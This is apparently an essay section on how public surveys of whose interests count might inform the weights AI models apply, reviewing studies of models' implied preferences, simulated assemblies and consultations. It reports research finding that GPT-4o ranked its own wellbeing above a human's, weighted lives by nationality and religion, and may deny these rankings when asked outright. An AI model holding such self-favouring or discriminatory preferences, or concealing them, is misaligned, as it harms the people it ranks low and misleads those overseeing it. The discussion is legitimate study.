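In these disputes, people objected less to writing down a weight than we might expect. The EPA kept a single price on every life, the burden of disease study kept counting years, and federal officials let Oregon rank treatments. People most strongly resisted numbers that gave less to some because of their age or disability, which Rule 9 of the German code also forbids. NICE's severity weights lasted longer. They may be easier to accept because anyone can become severely ill, though NICE also introduced them in a different country and after years of consultation.

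Better surveys would have answered only some of the critics. If Oregon had asked more disabled people to rate life with a disability, the deductions might have been smaller, but any deduction would still have reduced the value of saving a disabled person's life. A sound survey of older Americans might have led the EPA to drop its discount, or it might have confirmed the discount and left AARP just as angry. By contrast, GiveWell's staff might have relied more on the African survey if they had trusted the answers.

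The prediction that people will accept weights drawn from their own choices has not been fairly tested. Oregon's respondents rated health states, and respondents to the British survey behind the EPA's figure said what they would pay for protection, but neither group said whose interests should count for more. Experts appear to have set the burden of disease weights. Participants in the English choice experiment did choose whom to treat, but the government's plan for weights stalled, and the later weights had no clear basis in a survey. GiveWell relied only partly on recipients' answers.

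The cases are also a biased selection, because a weight that causes a scandal is better documented than one that people quietly accept. Nor does a protest prove that a survey was wrong about the public's views. Some of Shah and colleagues' respondents rejected the policies that their own choices seemed to imply, so the same person could honestly choose a younger patient in a survey and later sign a petition against an age weight. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to derive weights from a representative sample, show the resulting policy to the same people, including those it gives the lowest priority, and ask whether they would accept it.

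## Whether the methods can tell an AI system whose interests to weight

The Australian drug committee seems to have favoured children without writing down a weight. A language model can do something similar. Its developers train it on text and then on people's judgements of its answers, and nobody has to decide how much one person's interests should count against another's. But if the model later helps someone choose between people, its answers will imply some weights.

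### The weights that models pick up by default

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure these weights by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Each question asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and the model could answer only A or B. In one example, option A saved an OpenAI model from permanent deletion and option B saved a child from a terminal illness.

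The researchers asked each question ten times in each order, then fitted a statistical model much like the one behind the Moral Machine voting system:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ[(μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y)]

Each outcome has an average score and a spread, which allows for inconsistent answers. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted scores predicted 92% of choices between pairs of outcomes held back from the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. GPT-4o's answers therefore followed a fairly consistent order.

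To turn scores into something like a person trade-off, the researchers scored different numbers of lives from each country and fitted a curve:

score of N lives = a × ln N + b

Because ln is the natural logarithm, going from one life to ten adds as much to the score as going from ten to 100. If two countries have the same a, one life from the first is worth this many from the second:

N = e^((b of first − b of second) ÷ a)

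By this measure, GPT-4o weighted one Japanese life about the same as ten American lives, and one atheist life about the same as ten Christian lives. It also weighted its own wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years, above that of a middle-class American.

These ratios are less reliable than the ranking. Suppose b is 0.46 higher for Japan than for the United States. If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth about 1.6 American lives, but if a is 0.2, it is worth about ten. A low a means that the model's answers hardly depend on how many lives are at stake, so even a slight preference between countries can produce a ratio of ten. The Australian who would treat one child before 100 adults caused a similar problem for the averages in the person trade-off.

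The wording may also matter. The question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, without saying that the people in the other option will die. A model could read the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one, rather than decide whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes in wording. They translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors and relabelled the options, and the scores stayed closely correlated. But the main set of outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and a high correlation across such different outcomes could hide a large change in the gap between two nationalities.

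Mazeika and colleagues also say that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. Human respondents showed the same conflict between a stated principle and an implied ranking. The researchers trust the ranking, which they regard as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

### Giving the model a neutral option

A model forced to choose between two outcomes has no direct way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tended to answer B. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered A, but it stopped doing so when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or cut it to $1,000. They therefore treat "always A" as indifference, and averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50%. This is a sensible way to detect exact indifference,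 but it can't detect a slight leaning that the model would set aside if it had another option.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the option of expressing no preference, much as Bigman and Gray had done with people. They asked it to compare lives from the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues used, presenting every pair in both orders and repeating the test three times. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o had to favour one country, and its answers produced a ranking. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries had the same score.

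Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely a product of how researchers ask. The experiment only partly supports this. A model that has learned to endorse equality would choose the neutral midpoint whatever its leanings, because offering a midpoint is close to asking outright whether all lives are equal. Those leanings could still affect decisions that offer no midpoint. Someone chatting with an assistant can accept a refusal to rank people, but using the same model to sort a waiting list requires a ranking. The neutral answers are therefore the better guide for chat, while the forced answers are the better guide for sorting the list.

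Small changes in format also shifted the models' answers. When Khan and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of words, the shift was often larger than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a more extreme example, from *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% under a logically equivalent one. The researchers warn that this result depends on the particular wording and models they used. Still, a developer who took a weight from a single version of a question could be measuring mostly the effect of its wording or format.

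Tests on models can include attributes that the designers of public surveys leave out. Yan, Zhu and Xu (2025) ran 11,200 trials of ethical dilemmas on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varying race and disability as well as age, gender and appearance. The Moral Machine's designers had excluded race, so its results include no public average to compare with a model's choices on race. Few people would want such an average, and a developer doesn't need a survey to know that favouring one race is a fault in a model.

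The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rank people differently. The newer ones are worth testing because, in the study, more capable models were more decisive and their preferences were more similar to one another's. If that trend has continued, a person whom one assistant ranks low has little to gain by switching to another.

### A citizens' assembly without citizens

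Mazeika and colleagues wanted to replace weights that nobody had chosen with ones that the public might accept. They thought a citizens' assembly would be a good source, but simulated one instead of convening it:

1. They drew profiles from American census data, including age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state. They gave each profile a political party at random, Democrat or Republican.
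2. For each question, a language model answered as six of these people in turn.
3. The share of the six votes for each outcome became the target.
4. They trained a smaller model to reproduce those shares.

The smaller model's choices matched the simulated majority's on 73.2% of the test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. This is good evidence that developers can move a model's choices towards a target, but much weaker evidence that the target represents the public.

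The simulated citizens did not deliberate, since they heard no evidence and never spoke to each other. The researchers instructed them to take account of their "personal biases and beliefs". They also instructed Republicans not to be moderate and Democrats not to be far left, and so decided in advance some of what the two sides would disagree about.

Six votes are also a very small sample. If 60% of all the simulated citizens would favour an outcome, a random six would give it a majority only about 54% of the time, split evenly 28% of the time, and favour the less popular outcome 18% of the time. Training on more than 10,000 questions should average out much of this noise, but it can't correct errors that all the simulated citizens share because one model simulates them all.

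Khan and colleagues found evidence of such errors. They asked five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from 15 countries would. On average, the gap between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.1 times the gap between people's answers in different countries. Better instructions reduced this to 1.9 times. So a developer who wanted to know what Nigerians think would have done better to use real Germans' answers than a model's impression of Nigerians. The models dated from 2024 or early 2025. Current ones may be better mimics, but a developer would need real people's answers to find out.

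Mazeika and colleagues report that retraining reduced the model's political bias. They illustrate their aim with an exchange rate of one American life to one Norwegian life. But they do not report the retrained model's exchange rates, so the experiment does not show whether the model came to weigh people more equally.

Even a perfect simulation would lack part of what gives an assembly its authority. Revel and Pénigaud observe that such proposals borrow the legitimacy of citizens' assemblies. People may accept an assembly's verdict because citizens like them heard the arguments and could have refused to agree. When a simulated pensioner votes to give pensioners' interests a low weight, neither the simulation nor any real pensioner has agreed to it.

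### What developers have asked the public

Developers have also consulted real people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the rules that had support across groups with different opinions. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank alternative answers to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its published rules for its models and revised some of the rules.

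Both projects asked participants how a model should behave. They could vote for a rule that an assistant should be impartial, or rank a cautious answer above a blunt one. Neither project asked them how large a benefit to one person would justify a given loss to another. At most, the votes on rules resembled the attitude questions in health surveys.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written answers to a more open question. The 1,500 respondents, English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, imagined giving an AI system core principles. They described in two to five sentences the traits it should have and the behaviour they did not want. About 49% asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25%. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

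People typically spent 13 minutes on the survey's roughly 20 questions, so their answers show what came to mind first. Someone who asked for a truthful assistant may also have had firm views on whose interests it should protect, but the question did not prompt her to state them.

Ordinary training collects far more human judgements than any consultation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer uses its predictions to train the first. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison does not record why someone preferred an answer or how strongly. It also does not separate what people want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. Someone who prefers an answer that sides with a tenant against a landlord may believe that tenants deserve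 more protection, or may rent her own home. Dworkin would have counted only what people want for themselves.

These judgements can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which people rated pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. Their two ratings should have been similar, but 16.7% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart. The figure was 24.2% for a pair about a nuclear reactor, in which the prompts differed in their use of technical language. Unlike the stability studies, which described the same kidney patients in the same terms each time, this test changed the wording, and that was enough to shift some people's ratings.

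### The closest question so far

One consultation did ask who should come first. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports on the eighth round of its Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys in which people also vote on each other's ideas. In this round, 1,041 people in 64 countries considered how to share the wealth that AI creates. If a fund had a limited budget, 55% would give more to fewer people in genuine need instead of spreading the money thinly. 64% would serve the poorest regions first, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 65% would launch the fund where need was greatest, even if this made distribution slower.

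These answers are about whose needs to meet first, but they do not show that a poor person's interests should have extra weight. The same sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose $1,000 would add ten units of wellbeing for a poor family and two for a comfortable one. Someone who gave every unit equal weight would still help the poor family first. To find out whether respondents wanted to give poor people's interests extra weight, the survey would have had to keep the benefit the same for rich and poor, as the Australian researchers did with years of life.

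Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents chose free public services and 10% chose cash. Asked how a global fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust public institutions to run them, which would make the two answers consistent. 56% of respondents did distrust their government. But a developer who had seen only one of the answers could have misjudged what people wanted.

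The organisers do not present the survey as a representative poll. Participants needed reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. A question about priority for the old would have reached few old people. Infants, animals and future people had no say, which is part of the problem of standing that Baum describes.

### What the published rules leave open

Developers' rules do not supply the missing weights. Many developers say they aim to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale complain that this leaves companies to decide what the words mean. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to draft a letter evicting a family that is behind on the rent. Helpfulness favours the landlord and harmlessness favours the family, but neither word determines how much harm to the family would outweigh the help to the landlord.

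Anthropic's early constitution, a list of principles for training its models, drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One principle was to prefer the answer that people outside the West would be least likely to find harmful or offensive. It identified a group whose reactions should count but didn't specify how much weight to give them relative to other people's. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the public generally had no part in writing these principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which lists many values for a model to weigh, in no particular order, including the protection of vulnerable groups and the welfare of non-human beings.

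The rules that OpenAI published in 2025 ranked OpenAI's own instructions above those of a developer who builds a product with the model, and the developer's above the user's. But that ranking is about whose instructions the model should follow, and a person's interests can matter a great deal even if that person isn't entitled to give any. For example, a family facing eviction has a lot at stake in what the landlord's AI assistant does, even though the family never speaks to it.

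Rules like these leave the weighing to the model's judgement, much as Australia leaves it to a committee. Many of the Australians Sellars and colleagues interviewed would probably approve. Both approaches have the drawback that an outsider can discover the weights only by studying many decisions, as Mazeika and colleagues tried to do.

### Three ways to combine the same answers

If a developer asked the public for weights, the result would depend on how it combined the answers. The simplest method is to adopt the rule with the most support. Another is to average the weights people give. Training on human comparisons is closer to averaging because, according to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, developers combine conflicting preferences into one reward model.

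A third method is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. Revel and Pénigaud explain that on platforms such as Polis, people vote on one another's statements, and software uses the votes to work out which participants resemble each other. The software then favours statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X, works on the same principle.

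An invented survey of 100 people shows how the methods can conflict. Sixty people think a year of life should count the same at any age. The other 40 would give a 20-year-old's year three times the weight of a 70-year-old's. Each person also says which of three rules they could accept. A rule's bridging score, in the last column, is the share of the first group that accepts it multiplied by the share of the second group that does.

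| Rule | First group (60) | Second group (40) | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year counts the same at any age | 60 (100%) | 4 (10%) | 64 | 0.10 |
| A 20-year-old's year counts three times | 0 (0%) | 40 (100%) | 40 | 0 |
| Years count the same, but youth breaks ties | 27 (45%) | 28 (70%) | 55 | 0.315 |

Equality has the most support overall, while the tie-breaking rule has the highest bridging score. The average weight on the younger person is:

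(60 × 1 + 40 × 3) ÷ 100 = 1.8

An assistant that followed each method would then advise a hospital with one treatment and two patients as follows:

| Method | Both patients would gain 10 years | The 20-year-old would gain 7 years, the 70-year-old 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most support | Toss a coin | Treat the 70-year-old |
| Average weight | Treat the 20-year-old | Treat the 20-year-old (1.8 × 7 = 12.6) |
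| Bridging | Treat the 20-year-old | Treat the 70-year-old |

No two methods lead to the same advice in both cases, although they use the same 100 people's opinions. The advice also depends on the choice of average. The ratio of means, which Peasgood and colleagues prefer, would lower the weight to 1.36. The younger patient's seven years would then count as about 9.5, so the older patient would be treated first in the second case, as happens under bridging.

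Bridging is appealing when a developer must give one model to people who disagree. Most of the second group can live with the tie-breaking rule, and so can nearly half of the first. But the score doesn't depend on the size of the groups. If the first group had 960 members instead of 60, with the same percentages, 964 people out of 1,000 would support equality and only 460 would support the tie-breaking rule, yet the tie-breaking rule would still have the higher bridging score. A small group with unusual views can therefore block a rule that almost everyone else accepts. This is welcome when it protects a threatened minority, but less so when the group is merely prejudiced.

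The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it treated all 100 people as one group, equality would win with a score of 0.64. If people had voted mainly on other subjects, such as how friendly a chatbot should be, the groups might be unrelated to opinions about age. A developer could also form the groups by age, which would give old people something close to a veto over rules that put them last. There is a good case for doing so, but it rests on a moral judgment about who deserves protection, which can't be derived from the votes.

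### From a ventilator to a general assistant

Most of the surveys in health care and driving each asked about one kind of decision. A general assistant may help with many kinds, such as writing a will or choosing whom to hire, so a developer who wanted to use the surveyed weights would have to extend them to cases that no respondent considered.

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares this with a judge's work. A judge faced with a new case looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. When several patterns fit those decisions equally well, she has to choose between them by considering what would be just or make good policy.

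Survey answers leave the same kind of gap. Many people would give the last ventilator to a 25-year-old ahead of a 65-year-old. At least three rules fit that answer: give priority to younger people, to those with the most to gain, or to those who have had the least so far. Suppose a charity asks an assistant to fill the last place on a free computer course. The applicants are a 25-year-old who already works with computers and a 65-year-old who has never had the chance to use one. The first rule favours the younger applicant and the other two favour the older one. The ventilator answer doesn't show which rule to follow, and the evidence on proxy attributes suggests that respondents themselves may have had different rules in mind.

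Khan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that values in one area are a poor guide to values in another. They grouped 65 countries by their scores on six dimensions of culture, such as individualism, and tried to recover the groups from only some of the dimensions. With one or two dimensions, they did little better than chance, whether they used answers from real people or from models. National averages on broad cultural scales are very different from weights on patients, but the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a population's general outlook from a few of its choices.

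Applying a weight also requires a quantity to multiply. Health economists can apply a weight of 1.2 because they have already estimated how many QALYs each patient would gain. An assistant helping a manager decide who gets Christmas off has no such estimate. The kidney exchange algorithm avoided much of this difficulty by using the public's ranking only to break ties, which it could identify by counting transplants. Outside a few technical settings, an assistant will rarely be able to tell that two people's claims are exactly equal.

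The findings most likely to transfer are those that do not depend on a number. When given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's respondents said machines should not discriminate by gender, fitness or social status, and their reasons probably had little to do with cars. An assistant could follow such a rule when it screens job applicants or ranks requests for help. Giving people's interests equal weight can mean treating them differently, so the assistant would still have to consider facts about people that change what would help them. A doctor who ignored a patient's sex, for example, would give some patients worse care.

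The preference for helping more people over fewer may also transfer, provided the benefits are similar and nobody's rights are at stake. Some priority for people in greater need, which appears in both the Global Dialogues and the British surveys on severity, may transfer too. How much priority they should get seems less likely to transfer. The English public's weights for severity came from comparing illnesses, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for homelessness or debt.

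Weights on age and parenthood are much harder to transfer from one kind of decision to another. People may favour the young because they have more years left to live, which matters for a vaccine but not for a parking dispute. They may favour parents because a child could lose a mother, which isn't a risk when two colleagues want the same promotion. An assistant would also often have to guess these attributes from a name or a turn of phrase. And because millions of people may use the same assistant, a slight preference for parents in hiring could deprive childless applicants of many jobs, even if each decision looked like a reasonable tie-break on its own.

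Survey respondents usually act as impartial advisers, whereas an assistant normally works for one of the people involved. When a woman asks for help with a job application, she expects the assistant to help her get the job, even if a rival has three children and has been out of work for longer. If she asks it to invent a qualification, the rival's interests should count for something, but none of these surveys included a question about how much they should count.
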